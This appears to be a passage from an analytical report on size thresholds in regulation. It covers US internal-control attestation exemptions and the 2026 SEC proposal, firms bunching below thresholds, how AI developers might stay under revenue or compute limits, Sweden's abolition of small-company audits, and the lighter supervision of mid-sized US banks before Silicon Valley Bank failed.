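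Simple counts from the period are much less informative. Cooley PubCo (2021) reported Audit Analytics data for 2020 in which fewer auditors gave adverse opinions on controls, while more managers at companies without an attestation reported that their own controls were ineffective. Some of this is bound to happen when companies become exempt, because a company with bad controls then moves from the auditors' total to the managers' total even if its controls haven't changed. McCallen and colleagues avoid this problem by following groups defined by revenue.

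### What the study could have missed

A study can find no effect because there was none or because the study was too small to detect one. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists, and it is low when the outcome is rare.

Take an invented study with 500 exempt companies and 500 comparison companies, each observed for three years before the rule and three years after. Suppose 5 percent of companies misstate their accounts in a typical year. There are then 1,500 yearly observations for each group in each period, and the standard error of the difference-in-differences estimate, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

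√(4 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 1,500) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points.

By the usual statistical standard, the study has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 2.8 times the standard error. That is roughly 3.2 percentage points here, so the misstatement rate at exempt companies would have to rise from 5 percent to more than 8 percent. If it rose to 6 percent, an increase of a fifth, the study would miss the change about six times out of seven. A single misstatement often affects several years of accounts, so the observations are not fully independent and the chance of detecting an effect is probably even lower.

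A study of this size could still detect a large effect, though. Ge and colleagues estimated that an auditor would prevent about 38 percent of false reports of effective controls. If attestation prevented misstatements at the same rate, removing it would raise the misstatement rate from 5 percent to about 8 percent, an increase the invented study would detect nearly four times out of five. A null result from a similar sample is therefore evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

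The number of companies reporting material weaknesses may not show whether an exemption has made controls worse, even in a large sample, because the exemption also makes weaknesses harder to find. When a company has an attestation, its managers learn about any weakness the auditor finds, and the SEC noted only two cases in its recent data in which managers and auditors reached different conclusions. After an exemption, managers have to find weaknesses with less help. Suppose 20 percent of companies had a weakness before the rule, and managers and auditors together found three-quarters of them, so 15 percent of companies reported one. If the share with a weakness then rises to 25 percent but managers alone find only three-fifths, the reported figure is still 15 percent, even though controls have become worse.

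How much managers miss is uncertain. A 2006 report by the firm Lord & Benoit, cited by AFREF, estimated that only 8 to 15 percent of companies with ineffective controls would disclose them fully and accurately without an auditor's check. That estimate comes from the first years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, when managers had little practice in assessing controls, and it looks too low today. In the SEC's data, about 42 percent of companies in the smallest class reported ineffective controls between 2021 and 2024. If those were only 15 percent of the companies with ineffective controls, the total would exceed the number of companies in the class.

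Some misstatements also go undetected at first. The SEC warns that its restatement rates for recent years are too low because some companies have yet to correct their accounts. A study finished in 2024 can include at most about four years under the new rule. If exempt companies take longer to discover errors, part of any increase would appear only later. Abnormal accruals are a useful cross-check because they can be measured without anyone discovering a mistake, but they are a noisy measure, and a company with few sales has fewer accruals to misjudge.

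The COVID-19 pandemic may also have biased the comparison between the two groups, in either direction. The rule took effect in the pandemic's first months, and a drug developer funded by investors may have had a very different year from a company with $120 million in sales.

Perhaps the most important limit is that many of the exempt companies had already designed controls, documented them and had auditors test them. Those procedures would not disappear when the next attestation was cancelled. Krishnan and colleagues found that the benefit of attestation lasted for a few years at companies that dropped it, which is about as long as McCallen and colleagues could observe. The result from McCallen and colleagues is good evidence that stopping attestation did no great damage in the short run.

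A comparison of companies before and after they lost auditor attestation is much weaker evidence about companies that never had it, because it cannot include them. Some emerging growth companies have moved straight from the 2012 exemption to the 2020 one, and may grow for ten years without an auditor ever giving an opinion on their controls.

### The 2026 proposal

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to replace the mixture of size, revenue and age tests with one much wider exemption. A company would need an attestation only if its public float was at least $2 billion and it had been reporting to the SEC for at least five years. A company's class would change only if its float was on the other side of the $2 billion threshold in two consecutive years.

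The SEC estimates that 1,146 companies would still need an attestation. The other 81 percent, which hold about 6.5 percent of all public float, would be exempt. Most of them already are, but 1,596 would be newly exempt, around 60 percent of the companies that need an attestation today. The newly exempt companies include 964 that are now in the largest class. Some banks among the 1,596 would still need an attestation under separate banking rules.

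The SEC had not adopted the proposal by early December 2026. The public comment period ended on July 20, but staff were still meeting about the proposal on November 9, according to the SEC's *Comments on Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations* (2026). In the autumn, the SEC did finish a different rule, which does not affect attestation. It raised the limit below which investment advisers count as small when the SEC weighs the burden of new rules, according to Almazora's *SEC finalizes $1B small-entity threshold for RIAs* (2026).

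The SEC expects the whole package, which also cuts other disclosures, to save companies about $1.9 billion a year. It counted only $73,920 a year in costs because it lacked the data to quantify many of the effects, so the total leaves out any loss to investors from less reliable accounts.

The SEC discussed those losses in words, and expressed more doubt than the headline figure suggests. It acknowledged that dropping attestation may weaken companies' controls over time, and that most of the research concerns smaller companies. It expected less harm at the newly exempt companies because they are larger, better established and more closely watched by analysts. In 2024 managers reported ineffective controls at only 4.5 percent of companies in the largest class. But the SEC added that these companies may have good controls partly because auditors have been testing them, in which case the low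 figure is a poor guide to what would happen without that testing. It also recalled its earlier argument that reliable accounts may matter more at larger companies.

The evidence from the earlier exemptions does not readily apply to this group. A company with $1.5 billion in float and $900 million in revenue can easily afford the fixed cost of an attestation, and it has many sales that it could record incorrectly. The 2020 results are relevant mainly because the newly exempt companies would also start with controls that had already been tested, so they too might show little change for a few years.

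George Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, favours simpler classes but opposes the proposal in its present form. Georgiev (2026) objects that Congress meant the relief for emerging growth companies to be a temporary on-ramp, and that the SEC would make it permanent for most listed companies. A company that stayed below $2 billion would keep the relief indefinitely.

He also rejects the argument that the exemption is modest because the exempt companies hold so little of the market's value. In his view, that argument assumes every investor holds a slice of the whole market, whereas US securities law requires each company to inform its own shareholders. The SEC's figure seems a reasonable rough measure of total risk, though it is less reassuring to someone whose savings are in one of the 1,596 companies. Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so a group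 with 6.5 percent of the value can account for only a limited part of all possible losses.

The five-year condition is harder to defend on either view, because it has no upper limit on size. Georgiev names companies that could lose their attestation requirement just because they listed recently, depending on when a final rule took effect. They include Reddit, with a public float of $21 billion, and GE Vernova, a power equipment maker spun off from General Electric, with a float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees. GE Vernova spent years inside a listed company with audited controls and already obtains its own attestation, so the usual reason for sparing a newcomer does not apply to it. Georgiev would have current large companies keep their status and would shorten the waiting period for large spin-offs.

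The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Comment Letter in Response to the SEC's Proposal to Expand Scaled Disclosure* also draws attention to the effect of five years of lighter disclosure when companies of unprecedented size are listing. A group of audit committee members wants the SEC to drop the five-year condition and considers the increase in the size threshold too broad, according to the Center for Audit Quality's (2026) summary of their letter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports the proposal as a way to encourage companies to go public.

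NASAA (2026), the association of state securities regulators, calculates that the share of companies required to make full disclosures would fall from about 48 percent to 19.2 percent. The CFA Institute (2026), which represents investment professionals, advises investors to ask companies whether they plan to use the new exemptions.

The proposal may also face a legal challenge. Dodd-Frank exempts companies outside two size classes and lets the SEC define those classes. AFREF argues that the SEC cannot use that power to exempt four-fifths of all companies, because Congress chose which companies to exempt and gave the SEC no general authority to waive attestation. Georgiev has similar doubts. The SEC has a precedent in its 2020 redefinition of the same classes, but that change exempted a far narrower group of companies.

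It is also not obvious why the threshold should be $2 billion. AFREF points out that raising the old $700 million threshold in line with inflation since 2005 would give $1.15 billion, or $3.85 billion if it had followed the S&P 500. The SEC calculated both figures but used neither. A group of law professors who call themselves the "Shadow SEC" suggested replacing public float with measures such as revenue, assets, number of employees or business complexity, because float is a poor guide to what a company can afford. AFREF adds that executives can manage a company's float, and the SEC concedes that if companies begin to cluster just below $2 billion, more will be exempt from attestation than it has estimated.

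## Firms that stay small to avoid a rule

The SEC fears that companies will cluster below its proposed $2 billion threshold, as they did below the old $75 million threshold, at least for some years. A company that crosses such a threshold takes on the full cost of a duty at once, so a little growth can leave it worse off, and its managers may prefer to stay just below. Society then loses the protection the duty would have provided, plus whatever the company gave up to stay small.

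### Measuring bunching

Economists measure this avoidance by comparing the number of firms at each size with the number they would expect without the rule. Dharmapala (2022), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, used software to extract public float from company reports for 1993 to 2015. The study sorted companies with floats of $50 million to $150 million into bins $1 million wide and fitted a smooth curve to the number in each bin. It left the bins from $66 million to $83 million out of the fit because avoidance would distort those counts. The curve estimates how many companies would have been in that range without the rule.

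For 2003 to 2015, the curve predicted 1,121 yearly observations between $66 million and $75 million, but the data contained 1,272. These 151 extra observations are the bunching. The curve predicts about 125 observations for each $1 million in that range, so the excess is about as many as it would predict for a range $1.2 million wide. If every company responded to the $75 million threshold in the same way, those whose floats would otherwise have been up to $1.2 million above it would have moved below it.

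There was no detectable bunching before 2003, when the $75 million line did not yet matter. Of the 151 excess observations, 146 date from 2003 to 2009 and only 5 from 2010 to 2015. Dharmapala suggests that compliance became cheaper as companies and auditors gained experience. Uncertainty may also have mattered, because companies in the early years did not know what duties might come next and could not easily go back after crossing the line. The JOBS Act may also have given new companies less reason to stay below $75 million, since it gave them their own exemption from 2012.

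Companies that moved below the line should have left a gap above it as large as the excess below, but only about 56 observations are missing above the line, which is a weakness in the count. When Dharmapala instead used the distribution from before 2003 as the benchmark, scaled so that the excess and the gap matched, both came to about 107. By either estimate, roughly 8 to 12 companies a year bunched below the line.

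### How companies held down their float

*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) examines what companies did to stay below the $75 million threshold. It compares exempt companies with companies that were already above the threshold but worth less than $150 million. Those larger companies had little to gain from shrinking, because until late 2005 a company could leave the more heavily regulated class only if its revenue and float both stayed below $25 million for two years. The paper uses a difference-in-differences design to compare how the two groups changed between 1999–2001 and 2003–2005.

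According to the April 2008 draft of the article, exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely to have a float below $75 million a year later. Those with floats of at least $45 million cut investment by 3.3 percent of total assets relative to smaller exempt companies, and the number of shares held by outsiders fell by about 4 percent. They also became more likely to pay dividends or buy back shares.

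Some of the methods involved only timing. The SEC's test uses the float on a single day, the last business day of a company's second fiscal quarter. In that quarter, bad news as a share of exempt companies' good and bad announcements rose by 29 percentage points relative to the comparison group, though this result rests on only 175 company-quarters. Exempt companies were also slightly less likely to report a rise in earnings for that quarter, and their earnings rebounded in the next.

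Gao and colleagues could not tell whether managers held down their companies' public float to save shareholders money or to keep auditors from examining the managers' own conduct. If the second motive were common, the companies avoiding the rule would be the ones that most need an auditor. Dharmapala notes that the team found no sign of weaker governance at these companies, at least on standard indices.

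Ewens, Xiao and Xu studied the same threshold and two others in *Regulatory costs of being public* (2024). In a 2022 draft, Ewens and colleagues also found higher payouts and more bad news in the second quarter at companies just below a threshold, but no change in investment or in insiders' share of ownership. The companies had borrowed to replace the equity they paid out. This matters because cancelling a factory is a loss to the economy, while replacing equity with debt mostly changes who finances the company. The draft's narrow comparison around each threshold is cleaner, but it covers fewer companies and could miss a moderate fall in investment.

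### From bunching to a cost

Ewens and colleagues turn the extra borrowing into an estimate of what a rule costs. Suppose a company would choose a float of *z* if there were no rule, and the threshold is *T*. It can get down to *T* by replacing shares with debt, but too much debt has costs of its own, such as a higher risk of financial trouble. In their model this cost is

c·z·(1 − T/z)²,

where *c* depends on interest rates and on how costly extra debt is. The cost grows roughly with the square of the reduction, so companies just above the line shrink and companies far above it comply. Somewhere between them is a marginal company for which the two choices cost the same. Its borrowing cost therefore equals the cost of the rule.

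| Threshold and period | What began above it | Natural float of the marginal company | Estimated yearly cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million, 1994–2007 | Fuller disclosure | $27 million | $26,000 |
| $75 million, 2003–2007 | Both internal-control duties and earlier filing deadlines | $95 million | $122,000 |
| $700 million, 2012–2018 | Loss of emerging growth company relief | $838 million | $713,000 |

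These figures come from the 2022 draft. The published article puts compliance costs at 1.2 to 1.8 percent of market value for companies near the thresholds. For the median US listed company, the three sets of rules together cost 4.3 percent of market value, or 2.1 to 6.3 percent under other assumptions.

Dharmapala objects to this method's strong assumptions that companies manage their float entirely through debt and that the cost of doing so follows a particular formula. The formula has a squared term, which makes the result very sensitive to the marginal company's position. Dharmapala's estimate for 2003 to 2009 implies that companies gave up at most $1.6 million of float, which would put the marginal company at $76.6 million instead of $95 million. Using that number cuts the yearly cost from $122,000 to about $1,000. The substitution is unfair to Ewens and colleagues because they correct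 for companies that ignored the line, while Dharmapala's figure averages over them. Even so, the result can change by a factor of 100, so the method gives only a rough idea of the cost.

Dharmapala had earlier made a similar inference, estimating in a 2016 draft that auditor attestation had a net cost of $4 million to $6 million in present value. In the later version, Dharmapala gives no such figure and explains that a lack of bunching can mean either that a rule costs little or that avoiding it costs a lot. Bunching is therefore better evidence that some companies avoided the rule, and that nearly all of them later stopped, than it is of what the rule cost. Even a perfect estimate would include only the cost to the firm, net of any benefit to the firm itself, and would leave out the benefit to everyone else.

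### France's 50-employee line

A French company that wants to stay below 50 employees can use fewer financial tricks, because it has to manage with fewer people. In the years studied, the duties that began at 50 employees included setting up a works council that management must consult.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated the cost of the rules with a model in which better managers run larger firms. In the model, some managers who could run a firm of 55 or 60 people stop at 49. Those well above the threshold pay for the duties and hire somewhat fewer workers than they otherwise would. Using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007, Garicano and colleagues found the rules equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour, or about €55,000 a year for a firm with 60 employees paid €40,000 each. This burden grows with the workforce,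 unlike a fixed compliance cost, so the usual argument for sparing small firms applies to it less well.

The same pattern of firm sizes can mean a small or a very large loss to the whole economy, depending on whether wages can fall. If they can, they drop until firms hire the workers that larger employers no longer want, and small firms gain from cheaper labour. The estimated loss in this case was below 1 percent of GDP in an earlier working-paper version. If wages cannot fall, some of those workers stay unemployed, and the loss exceeds 5 percent. Workers lose most in both cases. Both figures measure the combined effect of the labour rules and their threshold, so they do not show how much France would gain by moving the threshold.

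### Where to draw the line

In the earlier cost formula, the best cut-off is the size at which a duty costs as much as the harm it prevents. The duty is barely worth having for a company just above that size, so if the company slips below, society loses little protection and the main loss is the effort spent on avoidance. Avoidance does more damage when the cut-off is far too high, because each company that slips below it escapes a duty worth much more than it costs.

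The number of firms near the threshold also matters. The $75 million threshold was close to the median float, which was about $80 million excluding companies with almost no float, so many companies were near it. Higher thresholds affect fewer companies, and a fixed cost is a smaller share of each one's value. But the marginal company at the $700 million threshold had a natural float 20 percent above it, compared with 8 percent at the $25 million threshold. The higher threshold brought more duties, which gave companies more reason to avoid it.

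### Making the step smaller

The most common proposal is to replace one large step in requirements with several small ones. *The Trouble With Bright Lines in Financial Regulation*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, recommends graduated bands for bank supervision and thresholds that rise with an index. It argues for these changes but does not test them.

The debt model suggests what would happen if a duty were split into two equal steps, each with its own line. Suppose firms are evenly spread and the cost of avoidance rises with the square of the distance moved. The split halves the cost of crossing each line, but the range of firms that avoid crossing it shrinks by only 29 percent. With two lines, about 41 percent more firms hold back in total, but each holds back less, and their combined avoidance cost falls by 29 percent. The US experience fits the prediction that more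 firms hold back, since Ewens and colleagues found bunching at all three of the lines they studied.

Measuring size over a longer period makes brief manipulation harder. The SEC has proposed calculating float from the average share price over ten trading days instead of one day's price (see Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of the Filer Status Framework*). This would reduce the effect of a one-day dip in the share price, but a company that spends a quarter releasing bad news could still lower the average.

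The proposal's requirement of two consecutive years above the line leaves a larger gap, because a company could keep its exemption by dropping below the line every other year. A company with floats of $2.6 billion, $1.9 billion, $2.6 billion and $1.9 billion in successive years would never meet the requirement. A test based on its two-year average, $2.25 billion, would put it in the heavier class. Nobody has yet measured how companies respond to either test.

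A government can also phase duties in after a firm outgrows an exemption. At a discount rate of 7 percent, a three-year delay reduces the present value of a permanent yearly cost by about 18 percent, so most of the motive to stay small remains. Investors seem to value delay. Two studies that Gao and colleagues cite found unusually high returns on small companies' shares when the SEC announced that these companies would have more time to comply, although hopes of a permanent exemption may explain some of the gain. Combining a delay with a size limit can still encourage firms to stay small. Emerging growth companies get five years of relief but lose it early if their float passes $700 million, and companies bunched below that threshold too.

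### What an AI developer could hold down

A developer can easily delay revenue by a few weeks, but holding it down for years is expensive. California and New York base their thresholds on revenue in the previous calendar year, so a developer heading for $505 million could start a $6 million contract in January instead of December and gain another year of lighter duties. To stay below $500 million for longer, it would have to turn customers away. If the heavier duties cost $1 million a year and half of each extra dollar of sales is profit, it would give up at most $2 million in sales to avoid them. Few developers will be that close to the threshold. They would give up more only if they expected the duties to cost much more than the paperwork, for instance by revealing something useful to competitors. Even then, firms usually outgrow the threshold. Ewens made the same point, "You're going to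 cross that threshold eventually," to Columbia Business School about listed companies.

Firms can also stay under a threshold by changing their corporate structure. US banks break up their operations to do this, according to *Regulatory Tripwires*, a law article on financial regulation. Moving sales into a subsidiary would not work for an AI developer, because the state laws count the revenue of affiliates. The developer could let an independent distributor sell access to its model and pay the developer a fee. But if the distributor kept 30 percent of $600 million in annual sales, the developer would give up $180 million a year to bring its revenue down to $420 million. That makes sense only for a developer that wanted a distributor anyway.

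Training compute is probably the easiest measure to keep below a threshold. A developer can stop a training run 2 percent short of 10^26 operations and is unlikely to notice much difference in the model. It may not even need to stop early, because developers can estimate compute from the number of chips, the running time and the share of the chips' capacity in use. A developer that assumes 35 percent of capacity was in use instead of 40 percent reports an eighth less compute. Listed companies have used similar discretion. Dharmapala describes a 2016 study by Gao in which companies facing higher compliance costs classed more of their shares as belonging to insiders, which lowered their reported float without changing anything else.

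A developer that actually trains with less compute ends up with a slightly weaker model, while one that delays a contract or adjusts an estimate has the same model, with the same risks, but fewer duties. Regulators could not rely on bunching to catch the second kind of developer. Dharmapala considered even 160,988 observations of public float fewer than ideal for the method, and only a handful of models are above the AI threshold. Regulators would instead have to inspect each developer's training records and sales contracts.

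## Sweden's end to compulsory audits for its smallest companies

The US exemptions removed an auditor's opinion on a company's controls but kept the ordinary audit of its accounts. Sweden went further on November 1, 2010, and let its smallest limited companies go without an auditor. These are private companies, and the person who runs one is usually its only employee, so few are likely to have outside shareholders who need protecting.

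Sweden's compulsory audit was meant to protect people outside the company. From 1983, every newly formed limited company needed an authorised auditor as a measure against economic crime, which mostly means tax and bookkeeping offences. According to *Avskaffandet av revisionsplikten för små aktiebolag* (2017), an evaluation of the reform by Sweden's national audit office (Riksrevisionen), auditors had to report suspected crimes to the authorities. If a company had not paid its taxes on time, they also had to criticise this in the audit report and send the tax agency a copy.

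### The limits and the forecast

A Swedish company must have an auditor only if it exceeds at least two of three limits for two years running. The limits are an average of three employees, 1.5 million kronor (about €136,000) in total assets and 3 million kronor (about €271,000) in turnover, at 2026 exchange rates. A new company can do without an auditor for its first two years whatever its size. When the exemption began, about 250,000 companies qualified for it, some 70 percent of all limited companies.

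The government expected the savings to help companies grow and hire. It also expected to lose some tax revenue, and it gave the tax agency 40 million kronor a year for a new kind of bookkeeping check.

| | Government's forecast | Outcome by 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible companies without an auditor | 40% in the long run | 60%, or nearly 175,000 companies |
| Average audit fee saved | 14,000 kronor a year | About 10,000 kronor a year |
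| Growth | Faster | Slower at companies that dropped their auditor |
| Tax revenue | 1.3 billion kronor a year lower | Unknown |

Companies saved about 1.75 billion kronor in audit fees in 2015, or just under 1 percent of turnover at the average company that dropped its auditor. Auditors had charged these companies low fees because there was little to audit. The forecast tax loss cannot simply be subtracted from the saving, because unpaid tax is a transfer from other taxpayers to the company.

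### Growth after dropping an auditor

Riksrevisionen used official business registers and data from Bisnode, a business-information company, to follow companies from 2007 to 2015. Among about 60,000 companies that existed before the reform, those that dropped their auditor in 2011 grew by about 2.1 percent a year, compared with 5.4 percent for those that kept one. But the two groups had started to diverge before any company could drop its auditor, so the reform cannot explain the whole gap.

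The evaluators therefore matched each company that dropped its auditor in 2011 with one or more that did not, in the same industry and with similar turnover, assets, staff, profitability and tax payments up to 2010. They discarded companies without a match and applied difference-in-differences to the remaining companies, about 11,000 in all.

The companies that dropped their auditor had about 5 percent lower turnover than the companies they were matched with after one year, and nearly 10 percent lower after four. They also had about 9 percent fewer employees. Between 2011 and 2015 they paid almost 7 percent less corporate tax. This follows from their lower reported sales, so it is not separate evidence of evasion. Of the companies that dropped their auditor, 84 percent survived, compared with 85 percent of the matched companies.

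Profit margins did not improve either, but the saving may have been too small to detect. Operating margins in the audit office's data had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points, so even a study of 11,000 companies could easily miss a gain of less than one point.

Riksrevisionen thinks tax evasion is the most likely explanation for the slower growth. An owner can leave some sales and their costs off the books, for instance by paying a worker in cash from unrecorded takings. The company then looks smaller but no less profitable, and without an auditor the owner is less likely to be caught. The evaluators point out that the drop came within a year of companies losing their auditors, as one would expect if owners had started hiding sales.

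A company that really was smaller would report the same figures. An owner who plans to cut back may drop the auditor at the same time, and matching companies on past results does not account for such plans. Riksrevisionen concedes that it cannot rule this out but thinks it is unlikely to explain most cases. Losing an auditor's advice could also have slowed growth.

The widening gap is another reason for doubt. By 2015 more than half of the eligible companies founded before the reform had dropped their auditor, so many of the twins probably had too. If owners start hiding sales as soon as the auditor leaves, the twins' reported turnover should also have fallen, narrowing the gap. Instead the gap nearly doubled, which lasting differences in ambition or opportunity would explain at least as well as hidden sales.

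The matched comparison is much better evidence than the raw one, but it does not establish how much of the gap came from not having an audit. It also leaves out companies founded after the reform, because they had no earlier results to match. About 70 percent of these newer companies had no auditor in 2015.

### Errors and lost warnings

Before the reform, the Swedish companies registry sent back about 6 percent of annual accounts for formal errors, such as a missing signature or income statement. By 2016 the share was almost 9 percent. Registry staff blamed the reform and said the errors were most common at new companies without an auditor. But the figures include companies with auditors, and the number of new companies had risen from 24,400 in 2009 to almost 50,000 in 2016. Parliament had halved the minimum share capital in 2010, so some of the extra errors were probably made by first-time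 owners.

Arithmetic errors can do more harm, because the registry publishes accounts even when its staff notice that the totals are wrong. Credit-rating companies then buy the figures. One of them, UC, found about 4,000 accounts with such errors in 2016, up from 2,500 in 2015. That increase came five years after the reform, so something else may have caused it.

The clearest effect of the reform is the loss of auditors' warnings. Auditors had sent the Economic Crime Authority about 300 reports a year, according to its staff, but sent almost none after the reform. Critical audit reports to the tax agency fell from about 5,000 a year to 1,500. The agency did not record how often it acted on them, so their value is uncertain. The crime authority now receives more of its reports from bankruptcy administrators, after companies have failed.

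Evidence that crime itself increased is weaker. *Effekter på den ekonomiska brottsligheten efter avskaffandet av revisionsplikten för mindre aktiebolag* (2016), a study by Ekobrottsmyndigheten, the economic crime authority, examined 325 reports of suspected crime from two months of 2015. Companies without an auditor were much more likely than others to have been founded to commit crimes. But criminals have good reason to avoid auditors, so this pattern would arise even if the reform had created no new crime. Riksrevisionen concluded that nobody knew whether economic crime had risen.

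It was also concerned that companies in cash businesses, where hiding sales is easy, often dropped their auditors. In hairdressing, beauty care and similar services, 77 percent did. But so did 69 percent in health care and 67 percent in computer programming, so cash can explain only part of the pattern.

The tax agency's new check did little to replace the audit. It reached about 1,050 limited companies a year, under 2.5 percent of new ones, and the agency did not target companies without auditors. Companies that went through the check made as many errors in their tax returns as companies that did not. If the whole 40 million kronor grant was spent on these checks, each cost about 19,000 kronor, nearly twice the average audit fee saved.

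No authority checked that companies above the limits had an auditor. Between 2011 and 2015, more than 5,400 companies dropped theirs illegally, although most complied the following year.

Riksrevisionen judged that the reform's drawbacks outweighed its benefits and recommended making the audit compulsory again. It estimated the saving in kronor but not the harm, so the recommendation depends on how much weight one gives the lost warnings and possible evasion.

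### The government's refusal and later proposals

The Swedish government rejected the recommendation in March 2018. In its response, *Riksrevisionens rapport om avskaffandet av revisionsplikten för små aktiebolag* (Regeringen, 2018), it called slower growth a weak indicator of tax evasion and noted that most EU countries had much higher exemption limits. It preferred other measures, including a digital filing service that catches many errors automatically. It also turned down parliament's request to consider exempting more companies.

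Another of its reasons was that Sweden no longer had enough auditors to return quickly to the old rule. The number of auditors had been falling before 2010 and fell faster afterwards. An exemption can become hard to reverse because the people who did the checking move to other work.

In 2021 an official inquiry into simpler rules for very small firms suggested considering much higher exemption limits of nine employees and 20 million kronor in both assets and turnover. In 2023 another official inquiry, into the use of companies for crime, drafted a full return to compulsory audits. It had considered auditing only certain industries, or letting only companies with a clean record opt out, but thought neither would prevent enough crime.

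By then about 500,000 companies, some of them inactive, had no auditor, according to *Yttrande över Bolag och brott* (2023), a review of the inquiry's proposals by Regelrådet, the body that examines the cost of new rules. Dissenting members of the inquiry put the cost of a full return to compulsory audits at up to 11 billion kronor a year, or about 22,000 kronor per company, and saw no proven effect on crime. The draft gave existing companies until 2030 to comply because there was a shortage of auditors.

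Business groups want the limits raised. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Skrivelse angående Riksrevisionens kommande granskning av revisionspliktens avskaffande för mindre aktiebolag* (2016), a letter from Sweden's main employers' organisation written before the evaluation appeared, disputed claims that the reform was linked to economic crime. Företagarna's *Höjd gräns för revisionsplikt skulle spara företagen miljardbelopp* (2026), from an association of small businesses, estimates that raising the employee limit to ten would save 1.3 billion kronor a year. It assumes that all 44,000 companies with five to nine employees would drop an audit costing 30,000 kronor. Only 60 percent of eligible companies had dropped theirs by 2015, and larger companies were less likely to do so, so the real saving would probably be much lower.

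The limits have not changed since 2010, even to account for inflation. In March 2026 a parliamentary committee report, Civilutskottet's *Associationsrätt*, recommended rejecting Social Democratic motions to make audits compulsory again for more companies. In June the government ordered five agencies to review the quality of companies' financial reporting (Regeringen's *Uppdrag att göra en översyn av systemet för finansiell rapportering*, 2026).

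### Creditors who can insist on an audit and those who cannot

About 40 percent of eligible Swedish companies still had an auditor in 2015, while fewer than 6 percent of exempt US companies buy an attestation. When audits are voluntary, lenders can learn something about a company from whether it chooses to have one. Suppose one company in ten hides debts, and 45 percent of honest companies keep an auditor but only 15 percent of the others do. Even if the audits uncovered nothing, a lender would find hidden debts at about 1 in 28 companies with an auditor and 1 in 7 without one.

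Keeping an auditor is a weaker signal where companies do so out of habit. An established Swedish company has to amend its articles of association to drop its auditor, so some may not have bothered. New companies make a fresh choice, and Öhman (2013) reported in *Nystartade bolags intresse för revision efter revisionspliktens avskaffande* that only about one in five wanted an auditor when the reform began. Because so few chose an audit, the lack of one is weak evidence about a new company.

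An owner can sensibly drop an audit that would have saved other people more than it cost, so the owner's choice is poor evidence that the audit was not worth its price. The owner decides whether to pay for the audit but is not personally liable for the company's debts, and since 2020 has had to put in only 25,000 kronor of share capital. A bank that distrusts unaudited accounts can demand an audit before it lends, or charge more for the loan. A small supplier may have too little bargaining power to insist on an audit, and the tax agency cannot set terms in advance because it becomes a creditor of every company that owes tax.

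Some countries' audit rules take account of who else is at risk. In Lithuania, a company that has received more than €500,000 in public support may need an audit even if it is below the size limits, according to the notes to Företagarna's comparison of European rules. Denmark has special rules for holding companies and for firms in "risk industries". It had exempted small holding companies in 2012 and allowed other firms a cheaper form of review. *Report on relief of the statutory audit obligation* (2019), by Denmark's national audit office, Rigsrevisionen, examined whether ministries had done enough to counter the unintended consequences of relaxing the requirement.

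Norway limits its exemption in another way, by requiring a company to be below all three size limits. A company with two employees therefore needs an audit if its turnover exceeds 7 million Norwegian kroner, about €600,000. *Abolition of Statutory Audit Obligation of Small Limited Liability Companies in Norway* (2018) discusses whether industries prone to tax evasion should lose the exemption. That would spare most small companies the cost and keep the audit where the most tax revenue is at risk, but honest businesses in those industries, such as hairdressers, would also have to pay for audits.

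## Lighter supervision of mid-sized US banks before the 2023 failures

When a small Swedish company fails, it may leave some suppliers and the tax agency unpaid. A bank failure can do far more harm to outsiders, because depositors at other banks may panic and withdraw their money too. Congress nevertheless lightened the supervision of mid-sized US banks in 2018. Five years later one of them, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), collapsed within two days of announcing a loss, and the government guaranteed all its deposits.

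### The 2018 law and the 2019 tiers

After the 2008 crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act imposed stricter standards on every bank with at least $50 billion in assets. These banks had to hold more assets that they could easily sell, undergo stress tests of how they would cope in a downturn, and write resolution plans for winding them up in an orderly way. Even some regulators, including Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, thought the threshold was too low.

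The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act of May 2018 raised the threshold at which banks automatically faced stricter standards to $250 billion in assets. It exempted banks below $100 billion immediately, but let the Federal Reserve keep the standards for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion where it saw a risk.

In October 2019 the Federal Reserve sorted banks with at least $100 billion in assets into four tiers. Category I holds the banks most important to the world financial system, Category II starts at $700 billion, Category III at $250 billion and Category IV at $100 billion. A bank can also move up a tier because of risk indicators such as cross-border business. The Federal Reserve (2019) presented the tiers as a way to reduce compliance requirements for less risky banks while keeping the strictest ones for the largest.

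SVB entered Category IV in 2021. The table, based on the Federal Reserve's analysis, compares the bank's duties when it failed with those it would have had under the earlier rules.

| Duty | Under the earlier rules | In March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Full rule, with quarterly public disclosure | None yet; reduced version due in late 2023 |
| Bank's own liquidity stress test | Monthly | Quarterly, from the third quarter of 2022 |
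| Federal Reserve stress test | Yearly from 2020 | Every two years, starting in 2024 |
| Bank's own capital stress test | Twice a year | None after 2018 |
| Counting unrealised losses on some bonds against capital | Required | Optional |
| Resolution plan for the parent company | From 2019 | None |

The liquidity coverage ratio divides a bank's easily sold assets by the cash it would expect to lose in 30 days of stress. The full rule requires a ratio of at least 100 percent. The missing resolution plan probably mattered least, since the bank held over 98 percent of the group's assets and had filed its own plan in December 2022.

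### How Silicon Valley Bank failed

SVB served technology companies and the investors who funded them. Those companies raised a lot of money in 2020 and 2021 and deposited much of it at SVB. The bank's assets grew from $69.9 billion at the end of 2019 to $208.6 billion two years later (Russo 2023, *Tailoring Liquidity Rules Did Not Cause the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*). SVB put most of the new deposits into long-term bonds.

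Then interest rates rose. A ten-year bond that pays 1 percent loses about a quarter of its price if new bonds pay 4 percent. SVB's customers were also withdrawing cash as investment in technology slowed. When the bank's model showed too much interest-rate risk in April 2022, managers changed the model's assumptions about deposits. They also removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates.

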